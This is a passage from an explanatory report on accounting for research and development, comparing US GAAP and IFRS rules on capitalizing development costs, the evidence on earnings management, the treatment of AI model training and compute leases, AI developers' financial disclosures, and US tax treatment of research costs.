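| **Total** | **101** | **42** | **61** |

The accountants agree on the first seven costs. The equipment adds only $4 million because the company capitalizes it and records a fifth of its price as an expense each year.

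The company is already selling sensors from the first production runs while its engineers are still correcting the design. The narrow reader excludes this engineering from R&D as follow-through in early commercial production, while the broad reader includes it because the design was not yet ready for manufacture. They also disagree over whether the redesign's 10% gain in accuracy is a significant improvement or routine refinement. Finally, they divide the shared costs differently, because researchers occupy 25% of the floor space but make up 40% of the staff, and either is a reasonable basis.

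The broad total is 45% higher than the narrow one, which raises R&D from 10.5% of revenue to about 15%. Neither accountant is trying to make the company look better. Profit is the same either way, unless some of the disputed costs are treated as production costs and kept in the value of unsold stock until a later year.

If the company keeps to one interpretation, its R&D trend over time remains informative. Comparing its figures with a competitor's is riskier, because the required disclosure does not show which interpretation either company used.

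Reported R&D figures can also include costs that fall outside the accounting definition. The IRS's *Revised ASC 730 Directive* (2021), a guide for examiners of large companies' tax returns, warns that the R&D figure in audited accounts may include activities that Topic 730 excludes, as well as website work and some software for the company's own use. Some companies report R&D under broader headings, such as "Product Development" or "Research, Development and Engineering". A company must remove costs that Topic 730 does not cover before using the audited figure to support a research tax credit claim under the directive. The guide does not estimate how large these costs are.

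The best direct comparison of companies' R&D figures in SEC filings with their answers to the government's industrial research survey is a 1999 study by Hall and Long, which used data for 1991 and 1992. According to the National Academies' *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005), some figures differed because companies used different twelve-month periods or treated foreign research differently, and others because companies had applied different definitions, sometimes without meaning to. The survey answers were confidential, so Hall and Long could not publish detailed tables showing how much each cause contributed.

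## Capitalizing development costs under international rules

Companies that report under IFRS follow IAS 38, the IASB's standard on intangible assets. They expense research costs, as US companies do, but must capitalize development costs once a project meets six conditions. The FASB rejected similar conditions in 1974 because it thought they would leave too much to managers' judgment.

### Two phases and six conditions

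The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) defines research and development much as Topic 730 does, but it requires a company to divide each project into a research phase and a development phase. The research phase includes looking for alternative designs and choosing among them, while the development phase includes building and testing the chosen design. Under IAS 38, unlike US GAAP, the split can affect profit. If a company cannot tell the two phases apart, it treats the whole project as research and expenses it.

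In the development phase, the company capitalizes its costs if it can demonstrate all of the following:

1. It is technically feasible to complete the asset so that it can be used or sold.
2. The company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably generate economic benefits, and the company can show how, for example by showing that a market exists.
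5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish the work and to use or sell the result.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

The list resembles the eight conditions that Gellein and Newman proposed in the United States in 1973. Companies can often meet the sixth condition with payroll and project records, but the others rest largely on managers' plans and forecasts. For instance, a company can use a business plan to show that resources are available, and can support the plan with a lender's stated willingness to fund it.

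A company must capitalize development costs once a project meets the conditions. In practice, judging whether feasibility has been proven gives the company some room to expense or capitalize the costs as it prefers.

### From first cost to final write-off

The asset includes only costs the company incurs from the date the project first meets all the conditions. These are costs directly attributable to the project, such as materials, staff pay and patent registration fees. General overheads and the cost of training staff to operate the asset do not count.

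A company may never capitalize costs that it has already expensed, even if the project succeeds after years of doubtful research. It also cannot raise the asset to its market value, because IAS 38 permits this only where an active market exists and rules out such a market for patents, since each is unique.

Amortization starts when the asset is ready for use, which may be before the first sale. The company spreads the cost over the asset's useful life according to how it expects to use up the benefits, or evenly if it cannot determine a pattern. It reviews the useful life at least once a year.

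The company must also check for impairment, which occurs when an asset's recorded amount exceeds what the company can recover by using or selling it. A separate standard, IAS 36, requires this test every year for an asset not yet ready for use. In an example in IAS 38, a company has capitalized 2,100 currency units on an unfinished production process but expects to recover only 1,900, so it immediately charges 200 against profit. It reverses the charge if the prospects later improve enough.

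Companies disclose the total R&D they expensed in the year. For each class of intangible asset, they also disclose additions from internal development, amortization, impairment and the income statement lines that include the amortization. US companies with no capitalized development have no comparable asset figures for it to report.

IAS 38 has looser rules for research that a company buys. The price is presumed to reflect the buyer's expectation of benefits, so a buyer can record a purchased project as an asset whether it acquires the project alone or as part of a business. The two drug companies in the earlier example, which each acquired a medicine worth $200 million, would both record an asset under IFRS. They would still expense the costs of later trials unless those costs met the six conditions.

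### A $100 million project under both systems

Suppose a company spends $100 million over three years to develop a medical scanner. Halfway through the second year, when the company has spent $60 million, a prototype passes its tests and the board approves a funded plan to sell the scanner. The project now meets all six conditions. The scanner goes on sale at the start of year four, and the company expects to sell it for four years.

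| Year | Spending ($m) | Expense, US GAAP ($m) | Expense, IAS 38 ($m) | Asset at year end, IAS 38 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **100** | |

Under IAS 38, the company reports no expense for the $20 million it spends on the scanner in year three, then reports a $10 million expense in year four, when it spends nothing. If a rival makes the scanner obsolete at the end of year five, the company must write off the remaining $20 million, whereas under US GAAP it would have no asset to write off.

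The amount capitalized depends heavily on when the project meets the conditions. If managers had judged the scanner feasible at the start of year two, after $40 million of spending, the company would have capitalized $60 million instead of $40 million. Its pre-tax profit in year two would have been $20 million higher.

### Converting one set of accounts into the other

An analyst can convert R&D expense from IFRS to an approximate US figure with one line of arithmetic:

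US-style R&D expense = reported R&D expense + development costs capitalized this year − amortization and impairment of capitalized development

For the scanner, this gives 20 + 20 − 0 = $40 million in year two and 10 + 0 − 10 = $0 in year five. If the company reports amortization or impairment in another line, such as cost of sales, the analyst removes it from that line instead. The analyst also takes the development asset off the balance sheet, reduces equity by the same amount less tax, and moves the year's capitalized costs from investing to operating cash flow.

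The German carmaker BMW Group publishes all the figures needed for the first step.

| € million | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | 7,755 | 9,078 | +17.1% |
| Minus development costs capitalized | 2,604 | 3,525 | +35.4% |
| Plus amortization | 2,387 | 2,089 | −12.5% |
| R&D expense | 7,538 | 7,642 | +1.4% |

BMW spent €1,323 million more on R&D in 2024 than in 2023, but its R&D expense rose by only €104 million. If it had expensed all its R&D spending, its 2024 profit before tax would have been €1,436 million lower. At an assumed tax rate of 30%, the reduction after tax is about €1 billion, or 13% of the BMW Group's net profit of €7,678 million. For 2023, the same adjustment lowers profit before tax by only €217 million.

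The difference will narrow or reverse if BMW amortizes more development costs than it capitalizes. The BMW Group reports that its R&D spending fell 8.4% in 2025, but it is still amortizing development costs it capitalized in earlier years.

Converting from US GAAP to IFRS is much harder, because US accounts do not show when each project would have met the six conditions. Analysts often use the rough approximation that companies capitalize all their R&D, or a standard share of it. *Can the Stock Market Capitalize R&D Expenditures?* (Ryu and Zarowin, 2026) reports that among UK companies that began capitalizing when they adopted IFRS, a quarter capitalized about 10% of their R&D or less, and another quarter at least 50% to 60%. Rates also varied widely within a single industry, and the average company's rate moved by 15.5 percentage points over the few years studied.

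### Carmakers and drug companies

BMW capitalized 38.8% of its R&D spending in 2024. The BMW Group said spending rose mainly because of digital and electric technology across its range, and it was also developing successors to its X3 and X5 models. A carmaker replacing an established model already has factories, dealers and a record of past sales. Well before the new car is finished, it can therefore argue that the car is feasible and has a market. Much of the remaining work, such as building and testing prototypes, is expensive.

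Drug companies usually capitalize little of their own development spending. A medicine may fail in its last trial or be refused by a regulator, so companies commonly treat approval as the point at which they can demonstrate feasibility. By then they have done most of the development, and the rules bar them from adding past expenses to the asset. Ryu and Zarowin note that UK healthcare companies that kept expensing under IFRS said they did not meet the conditions because future benefits were uncertain.

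A drug company that spent €9,078 million on R&D, as BMW did, and capitalized nothing would report the full amount as R&D expense, compared with BMW's €7,642 million. Its balance sheet would omit even a medicine about to earn billions, unless the company had bought the project from someone else.

A carmaker's projects can also fail. In 2025 Porsche, part of the Volkswagen Group, postponed some electric cars and a planned electric platform, the latter until the 2030s. Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* lists €2,551 million of impairment losses on intangible assets, property and equipment, up from €585 million a year earlier, and attributes the increase partly to Porsche's capitalized project costs. Volkswagen includes these losses in cost of sales, so an analyst who adjusts only an R&D line would miss them. Under full expensing, the development costs would have reduced profit in the years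 Porsche did the work.

### Information or earnings management

Managers know more than investors about which projects are close to success. Capitalization could reveal some of this knowledge, because a company has to justify the asset to an auditor. But capitalizing costs also raises current profit, which gives managers a reason to be optimistic about a project's chances.

Oswald and Zarowin (2007), in *Capitalization of R&D and the Informativeness of Stock Prices*, tested whether capitalization helps investors anticipate profits. UK rules in the 1990s let companies choose whether to capitalize development costs that met five conditions. The sample covered 201 electronics, engineering and software companies from 1991 to 1999, with 834 company-years of expensing and 168 of capitalizing. Oswald and Zarowin restated the capitalizers' earnings as if they had expensed everything, then measured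 how closely each year's share return was related to earnings over the next three years.

Current returns were more strongly related to future earnings for capitalizers than for expensing companies. Extra future earnings equal to 10% of the share price were associated with a current return about 6 percentage points higher for capitalizers, compared with about 3.5 points for expensing companies. This suggests that capitalizers' share prices already reflected more of their future earnings.

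The companies had chosen their own accounting, however, and those that capitalized development costs tended to be younger, smaller and riskier. Oswald and Zarowin corrected for this statistically. They also repeated the test without 245 company-years in which the company had probably failed the conditions. The extra effect shrank from 2.5 points to 1.8 and was only marginally significant, so part of the original result came from comparing successful research programs with unsuccessful ones.

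French evidence suggests the opposite. *Accounting choice and future performance* (Cazavan-Jeny, Jeanjean and Joos, 2011) examines companies between 1992 and 2001, when French rules also allowed a choice. Companies that capitalized spent less on R&D and had more debt than those that expensed, and they tended to capitalize when they needed to reach a profit threshold. Capitalization generally had a negative or neutral association with later performance, so investors would have been wrong to take it as good news. Cazavan-Jeny and colleagues could not determine whether managers were manipulating profit or were bad at predicting which projects would pay off.

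IAS 38 replaced the free choice with a requirement, but German companies' behavior under it suggests that considerable discretion remained. Dinh, Kang and Schultze (2016), in *Capitalizing Research & Development*, examined 887 company-years under IFRS from 1998 to 2012 among the 150 largest listed German companies. Companies capitalized development costs in 401 of those company-years, and the capitalized amount averaged 36.2% of that year's R&D spending.

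For each company-year, Dinh and colleagues calculated earnings with all R&D expensed and again with all of it capitalized. They classed the year as suspect if a target (analysts' forecasts, the previous year's earnings or zero) lay between the two figures. Suppose a company with €20 million of R&D would earn €95 million under full expensing and €115 million under full capitalization. If analysts expect €100 million, the company can meet the forecast by capitalizing a quarter of its R&D.

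Analysts' forecasts fell in this range in 41.4% of the years when companies capitalized, compared with 16.9% of the years when they expensed everything. Larger research budgets widen the range, which makes a year more likely to count as suspect, but Dinh and colleagues still found the link between targets and capitalization after controlling for R&D intensity.

Investors seem to have valued capitalized R&D differently depending on whether the company needed it to meet an earnings target. Across the sample, capitalized R&D had no clear association with a company's market value. In suspect years, about a third of the sample, the association was negative. It was positive among companies that could meet their targets without capitalizing, about half the sample. The two claims about capitalization are therefore compatible. Capitalizing can convey private information when a company does not need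 the extra profit, but it loses credibility when the company does. An investor can make a similar check by recalculating a company's earnings as if it had expensed all its R&D and seeing whether it would still have met its target.

Dinh, Eierle and colleagues (2015) found that from 2000 to 2007, analysts' forecasts were less accurate and more widely scattered for research-intensive German companies that capitalized development costs. Capitalization may have confused the analysts, or companies with less predictable businesses may have been more likely to capitalize.

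The UK's move to IFRS from 2005 offers a better test, because the same companies reported under both systems. Ryu and Zarowin identified 86 companies that went from expensing all their R&D to capitalizing some of it, and 104 that kept expensing all of it. They compared how share returns responded to R&D spending in the three years before and after each company switched to IFRS.

| Change in share value associated with £1 of R&D | Before IFRS | Under IFRS |
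|---|---|---|
| Companies that began to capitalize | £2.94 | £2.13 |
| Companies that continued to expense | £2.77 | £0.21 |

Before the switch, investors valued the two groups' research almost equally. Afterward they valued it very differently, which suggests they had not known which companies had projects close to completion. Most of the change came from investors placing a lower value on research at companies that still had nothing to capitalize.

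For some companies, the later period ran to 2010 and included the financial crisis, which may have hurt companies with distant payoffs most. Ryu and Zarowin found no similar split in how investors valued selling and administrative costs, so a general market shock is an unlikely explanation. A shock that particularly affected early-stage research remains possible.

Ryu and Zarowin also looked for signs that companies had capitalized too much. The 86 companies wrote off development assets in 17 of 258 company-years, compared with 28 write-offs of property and equipment. They conclude that US fears of unreliable research assets are probably overblown. But three years is a short time for a new product to fail, and the managers who decide when to capitalize development costs also influence when to write them off.

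Capitalization may also protect research budgets. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) found that companies that switched to capitalizing became less likely to cut R&D to reach an earnings target, while companies that continued to expense kept making such cuts. This fits Nix's argument that a cut adds less to current profit when a company capitalizes. It is less clear whether the accounting affects innovation itself. Motohashi, Takada and Tseng (2025) note that earlier accounting studies had not tested this directly.

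### The IASB's review of IAS 38

The IASB is reviewing the whole of IAS 38. According to an IASB staff paper (2026), the Board set the project's objectives and scope in May 2025, and its staff reported in May 2026 on what investors and other users want to know about intangible assets. The Board has also been using test cases to explore changes to the definition of an intangible asset and the conditions for recording one. In January 2026 it discussed which cases to use but made no decisions (RSM, *Documents issued during the quarter ended 31 March 2026*, 2026).

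On November 19, 2026, 12 of the IASB's 13 members voted to continue with two further pieces of work, according to the project page, *Intangible Assets* (2026). One is a targeted review of the rules on when to record an asset, starting with whether the problems that companies and others have raised show that the rules are not working as intended. The other is meant to improve disclosure in four areas that users identified. The two will run largely in parallel.

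The Board has not proposed any change to the six conditions. It will next decide the project's direction, including whether it can make separate improvements to IAS 38 or needs to do more work first. In slides from May 2026, before the November vote, the IASB's parent body, the IFRS Foundation (2026), expected a consultation document on intangible assets in 2028.

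## Accounting for software and for training AI models

No US accounting standard specifically covers the cost of training an AI model, so a developer has to apply rules the FASB wrote for research laboratories, packaged software or companies' own computer systems. The choice of rules determines when the cost reduces profit and whether it ever appears as R&D expense.

### The three US tracks

Software costs follow one of three tracks, depending on what the company plans to do with the software.

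| Track | What it covers | When the company capitalizes |
|---|---|---|
| R&D (Topic 730) | Research, and software written for a particular research project | Almost never |
| Software to be sold (ASC 985-20) | Programs that customers buy or license and run themselves | From technological feasibility until general release |
| Internal-use software (ASC 350-40) | Systems the company runs itself, including most hosted services | From the end of the preliminary stage until the software is ready for use |

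The FASB's 1985 exception covers software to be sold. A company expenses its development costs as R&D until the product reaches technological feasibility, then capitalizes the costs of later coding and testing. A product reaches that point when the company has done all the planning, design, coding and testing needed to show that it can build the product to its specifications. A detailed program design or a working model can serve as proof. Companies that write and test software in short cycles often have a working model only shortly before release, so they capitalize little or nothing.

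For internal-use software, a company expenses the preliminary stage, in which it compares options and decides whether to go ahead. It then capitalizes design, coding and testing, and expenses maintenance once the system is running. It also expenses "training", which in these rules means teaching staff to use the software.

A hosted service, which customers reach over the internet, counts as software to be sold only if customers may take a copy of the software without a significant penalty and could feasibly run it elsewhere. Otherwise it is internal-use software, even though customers pay for it. If a trained model counts as software at all, a chatbot on the developer's own servers is therefore internal-use software. A developer that licenses a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) for customers to run would look to the rules on software to be sold.

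Companies normally charge the amortization of software they sell or host to cost of revenue, so capitalizing the cost of developing that software permanently removes it from R&D expense.

### Did capitalized software inform investors?

In 1996 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, asked the FASB to abolish the 1985 rule. In *The Value Relevance of Intangibles* (1998), David Aboody and Baruch Lev tested whether the capitalized figures were useful, with data on 163 US software companies from 1987 to 1995.

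Companies that capitalized more development cost in a year tended to have higher share returns that year, and the software asset on the balance sheet was associated with the share price. Capitalized amounts also helped predict later earnings. Aboody and Lev found no support for the complaint that managers' judgment had lowered the quality of reported earnings. But they found larger errors in analysts' earnings forecasts for companies that capitalized more, which may explain why many analysts disliked the practice.

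As with the British evidence from the 1990s, companies with better products may have capitalized more, so the study cannot show how the same companies would have fared under full expensing. A program of that era might also sell for years with minor updates, so the findings may not apply to AI models.

### The new threshold for internal-use software

In September 2025 the FASB issued an amendment, ASU 2025-06, that removes the project stages from the rules for internal-use software. The board made the change because modern developers plan, code and test repeatedly instead of finishing one stage before starting the next.

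Under the amendment, a company starts to capitalize software costs when management has authorized the project and committed to fund it, and when it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended. Accountants call the second condition the "probable-to-complete" threshold. A project does not meet this threshold while significant uncertainty remains about development. Such uncertainty exists if the software has novel or unproven functions and coding and testing have not yet resolved the doubt, or if the company has not settled the most important performance requirements or keeps revising them substantially.

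The amendment becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, which means 2028 for companies that use the calendar year. Companies may adopt it earlier, so until 2028 two developers with identical projects can start capitalizing costs at different times.

Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* explains that the amendment does not change which costs are eligible for capitalization. A company can capitalize outside services and materials that it uses directly on the project, and employees' pay for the time they spend on it, but it expenses general overhead.

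Deloitte's guidance concerns companies that use AI tools to write software, but its reasoning also matters for companies that train models. Suppose a company prepays for one million AI credits and expects to use them all. In one month it uses 200,000 credits to build an approved system, 100,000 on maintenance and 50,000 on general research. It may capitalize the cost of the 200,000 credits used to build the system, and it expenses the cost of the other 150,000. The cost of the remaining 650,000 stays on the balance sheet as a prepayment.

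The answer can change if the company pays a fixed sum however much it uses. In another of Deloitte's examples, a company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) but expects to use only 600 million. The payment works like an access fee. Dividing it among projects by token use may only spread an overhead cost, which does not make it a direct cost of any project.

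By the same reasoning, an AI developer that rents chips by the hour for one training run has a direct cost. A developer that has committed to a large cluster for years, and uses it for training, experiments and customers' requests, has a weaker case for capitalizing any of the cluster's cost. Topic 730 is more permissive about shared costs and includes a reasonable allocation of them in R&D expense. Part of the cluster's cost may therefore count as R&D expense without qualifying to be capitalized as software.

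### Sorting the costs of a model

The table shows one reasonable way to treat the costs of a model that the developer will host itself.

| Cost | As R&D | As internal-use software |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments to choose a design | Expense | Expense |
| Licensed data that planned later models can also use | Capitalize, then amortize into R&D expense | Capitalize |
| Researchers' pay | Expense | Capitalize time spent directly on the model after the threshold |
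| Rented compute for the final training run | Expense | Capitalize if the developer rented it for that run |
| A run that fails | Expense | Expense, or write off any amount already capitalized |
| Fine-tuning before release | Expense | Capitalize |
| Fine-tuning after release | Expense if it is a significant improvement | Capitalize if it adds functions, otherwise expense |
| Answering customers' requests | Cost of revenue | Cost of revenue |

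Failed training runs are hard to account for under the software rules. If a run fails halfway and the developer abandons the model, the developer writes off the cost. If it fixes the fault and starts again, it could argue either that the first attempt was a necessary step toward the finished model or that the failure shows completion was not yet probable. A manager who wants to report a higher profit will prefer the first argument, because it supports keeping the cost on the balance sheet instead of expensing it immediately.

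Fine-tuning, or further training to adapt a model's behavior, raises a similar problem after release. One round may both teach the model to operate a spreadsheet, which looks like a new function, and correct its mistakes, which looks like maintenance.

A developer that capitalized every final training run would still expense much of its research compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a minority of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released, and that most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

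### For and against capitalizing a training run

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the economic argument in a 2025 interview with John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. In his example, a company spends $100 million in 2023 to train a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 it spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. If the company expenses training and has no other costs, it reports losses of $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each of the first two models brings in twice what it cost. If it instead charged each model's cost against that model's revenue, it would report profits of $100 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025.

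Amodei was describing the business rather than proposing an accounting rule, but his reasoning is the matching principle that Gellein and Newman started from in 1973. The case for applying it is strongest for a late training run. By then the developer has settled the design and secured the money, and it can predict some of the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes forecasting the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from much smaller training runs.

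Customers pay for a model's abilities, and according to the same report, some abilities remained hard to predict. A developer that must train and test a model to learn what it can do will struggle to show that no significant uncertainty remains. Developers also change their plans during a project, which suggests that the performance requirements are not settled.

The asset may not last long either. A new model can make its predecessor hard to sell within months, and prices fall even without one. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Amodei's example also doesn't show whether the $10 billion model will succeed, and that model is the asset a company would be showing investors at the end of 2025.

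US rules seem best read as requiring developers to expense the cost of training frontier models, because the developers are trying to produce abilities that no model has had. The case for capitalizing is stronger when a company trains a smaller model by a known method for a defined job, such as sorting insurance claims.

### One $1 billion training run

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on rented compute in year one to train a model. It releases the model at the start of year two and sells access for two years, earning $1.2 billion a year and spending $400 million a year on compute to serve customers. It has no other costs.

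| $m | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| **Training expensed as R&D** | | | | |
| R&D expense | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost of revenue | 0 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Operating profit | −1,000 | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| **Training capitalized over two years** | | | | |
| R&D expense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of revenue | 0 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
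| Operating profit | 0 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| **Training expensed in a single compute line** | | | | |
| Compute | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Operating profit | −1,000 | 800 | 800 | 600 |

Capitalizing removes the first-year loss and reduces gross profit in year two from $800 million to $300 million. The developer also reports no R&D expense in any year, even though it spent $1 billion developing a model. If a rival's model made this one worthless at the end of year two, a $500 million write-off would turn that year's profit into a $200 million loss.

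The single compute line gives the same profit as expensing. In this example, a reader can still work out what the compute was for because the developer trains in one year and serves customers in the next, but real developers do both at once. If this developer starts another $1 billion training run in year two, it reports $1.4 billion of compute. A company with the same revenue that spent $400 million on training and $1 billion on serving customers would report the same figure, though it would be far less profitable than this developer if both stopped training.

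Rapid growth in training costs would make the choice between expensing and capitalizing them unusually important. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a developer's annual training costs grew at that rate, from $1 billion to $4 billion to $16 billion, and it amortized each run evenly over the two years after the run ended. In the third year it would charge $2.5 billion against profit while spending $16 billion.

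### Renting capacity and leasing chips

A developer can also change when it records compute costs without capitalizing any training. Strauss and O'Reilly report that until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip supplier Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like equipment purchases, which spreads their cost over time.

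Under US rules, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control over specific equipment. The customer records the right to use the equipment as an asset and the payments it owes as a debt. If the lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, or the payments cover most of its value, it is a finance lease, which the customer accounts for much like a purchase on credit. Other leases are operating leases, and the customer normally spreads their cost evenly over the lease term.

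If a developer pays $100 million at the end of each year for five years and the interest rate is 6%, the payments are worth about $421 million at the start.

| $m | Cloud service | Operating lease | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, year 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 |
| Interest, year 1 | 0 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Total charge, year 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 109.5 |
| Total charge, year 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.9 |
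| Total charge, five years | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |

The finance lease raises first-year operating profit by $15.8 million but lowers profit before tax by $9.5 million, because interest is deducted after operating profit. If the developer uses the chips only for research, its R&D expense is $84.2 million instead of $100 million for the same computing. Reported operating cash flow is also higher, because the developer reports most of each payment as repayment of debt.

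The category of the cost may change too. In accounts that group costs by nature, a cloud bill is a computing cost, while the yearly charge on a leased chip is amortization. A developer that switched from cloud services to leased chips could report slower growth in compute expense while using more compute, unless it included the amortization in compute expense. Profit measures that exclude depreciation and amortization, as many companies' adjusted figures do, would omit the entire cost of a finance lease.

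Owning data centers would take this further, since a company depreciates a building over decades. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

Press figures for Anthropic's total compute bill rose quickly as its plans and contracts became public. In late September, Almazora (2026) reported $518 billion in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Three weeks later, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reported $750 billion, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation, in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*. Sacra puts purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion as of the November 2 amendment to Anthropic's filing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of September 30. Some of those leases have not begun,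 so they are not yet on the balance sheet.

### What AI developers disclose

Developers differ in how far their published figures let a reader separate research from serving customers.

| Company | Source of the figures | R&D total | Training and serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Press reports of its accounts | Reported for the first half of 2025 | Not separate in the 2025 headline figures |
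| Anthropic | US registration statement | Required by Topic 730, but absent from press summaries | Estimated split of compute between R&D and customers |
| SpaceX | Results of its AI business | Not visible from segment profit | Not visible from segment profit |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong prospectus | Yes | Compute within R&D shown separately |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong prospectus | Yes | Training compute shown separately |

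OpenAI has not published its 2025 accounts, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the audited figures and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and a supplier of its computing, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and about half of its total costs.

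OpenAI's accounts include a cost of revenue line, which shows that the company groups costs by function. The Information, a technology news outlet, had earlier reported that OpenAI's R&D expense was $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, more than its revenue of $4.3 billion in the same period. But R&D expense includes salaries, experiments and failed runs, so it is not the same as the cost of training the models OpenAI sells.

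Anthropic's accounts are public, and its annual figures are audited. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure costs were $8.945 billion, or 55% of revenue. Most of this went to R&D, and by the filing's estimate less than a third served customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Compute for customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, which is less than about 18% of revenue.

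This split is more informative than the single line, but it depends on how Anthropic assigns the cost of shared machines. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the company typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it pays for chips whether or not customers use them. If researchers use the spare capacity at night, the company could charge research only the extra cost of running the chips, or it could charge research a full share of the cost, which makes serving customers look cheaper.

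The compute split also leaves out researchers' pay, data and other costs that an R&D total would include. Topic 730 requires Anthropic to disclose that total, but Sacra's and EconoTimes's summaries of the filing do not give it, so readers cannot use them to compare Anthropic's R&D expense with OpenAI's.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% from the second quarter while revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. A reader can't tell from the compute line whether Anthropic needed that capacity for customers, in which case its sales had become less profitable, or for research, in which case it had chosen to invest more.

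Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to ask for more disclosure. Anthropic does not report how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. It also does not disclose how much it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though more than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that US oil and gas producers already must report volumes, average prices and average production costs under common definitions. Similar figures would help investors judge the cost of serving customers, but would reveal little about research, which has no agreed unit of output.

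Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Before the sale, investors had to weigh the company's accounts without a list of critical audit matters, the judgments the auditor found hardest to test. Cape Fear Advisors explains that this list first appears in a newly public company's annual report.

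SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, reports on its AI business as one part of a larger company. Parekh attributes SpaceX's first profit since its stock market listing to that business. But SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Its prospectus describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, when the full capacity is in use. The agreement covers two data-center clusters and runs through May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A profit for the AI business could therefore come from renting machines to a competitor while SpaceX's own models lose money.

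Two much smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published more detail when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses report cost of sales and R&D on separate lines. Zhipu reported R&D expense of about 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, seven times its revenue, and disclosed that roughly 70% of it was for computing services. IAS 38 requires both companies to capitalize development costs that meet its six conditions, but they charged large training costs to R&D expense.

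MiniMax's prospectus lists the cost of cloud computing for training separately. In the first nine months of 2025, that cost was about $142 million, or nearly four-fifths of the company's $180 million R&D expense.

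## How US tax law treats research costs

US companies deduct research costs from taxable income under Section 174 of the Internal Revenue Code and, since 2025, under Section 174A. Congress has changed the timing of these deductions twice since 2017, while the accounting rule for R&D expense has stayed the same. Section 41 also provides a credit, which directly reduces the tax owed, for a narrower set of research costs.

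### From 1954 to the 2025 law

Before 1954, the tax code had no specific rule for research costs. Companies deducted ordinary business expenses and capitalized costs that created lasting assets, and research costs could fit either category. If a company capitalized a project's costs, continued the project and could not tell how long its benefits would last, it had no way to deduct those costs, according to a House report quoted in *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA* (Levy and Christenson, 2025).

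Section 174, enacted in 1954, let companies deduct research costs immediately or spread them over at least five years. Few seem to have spread them. After Statement No. 2 took effect in 1975, most companies therefore subtracted research costs from profit in the year they incurred them, both on their tax returns and in their reports to shareholders.

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 ended this choice for tax years beginning in 2022 or later. Companies had to amortize domestic research over five years and foreign research over fifteen. The law also treated all software development as research. A company that abandoned a project had to keep amortizing its cost, whereas under IAS 38 it would write off the asset at once.

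Congress adopted the change mainly to raise revenue to offset the act's tax cuts, as Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) explain in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*. Many lawmakers and executives expected Congress to repeal it before 2022, but no repeal passed in time. Another argument for the change was consistency, since tax law generally requires companies to capitalize spending that creates an asset lasting more than a year. The argument against it is that research also benefits people who do not pay for it, so companies do too little of it unless governments encourage them.

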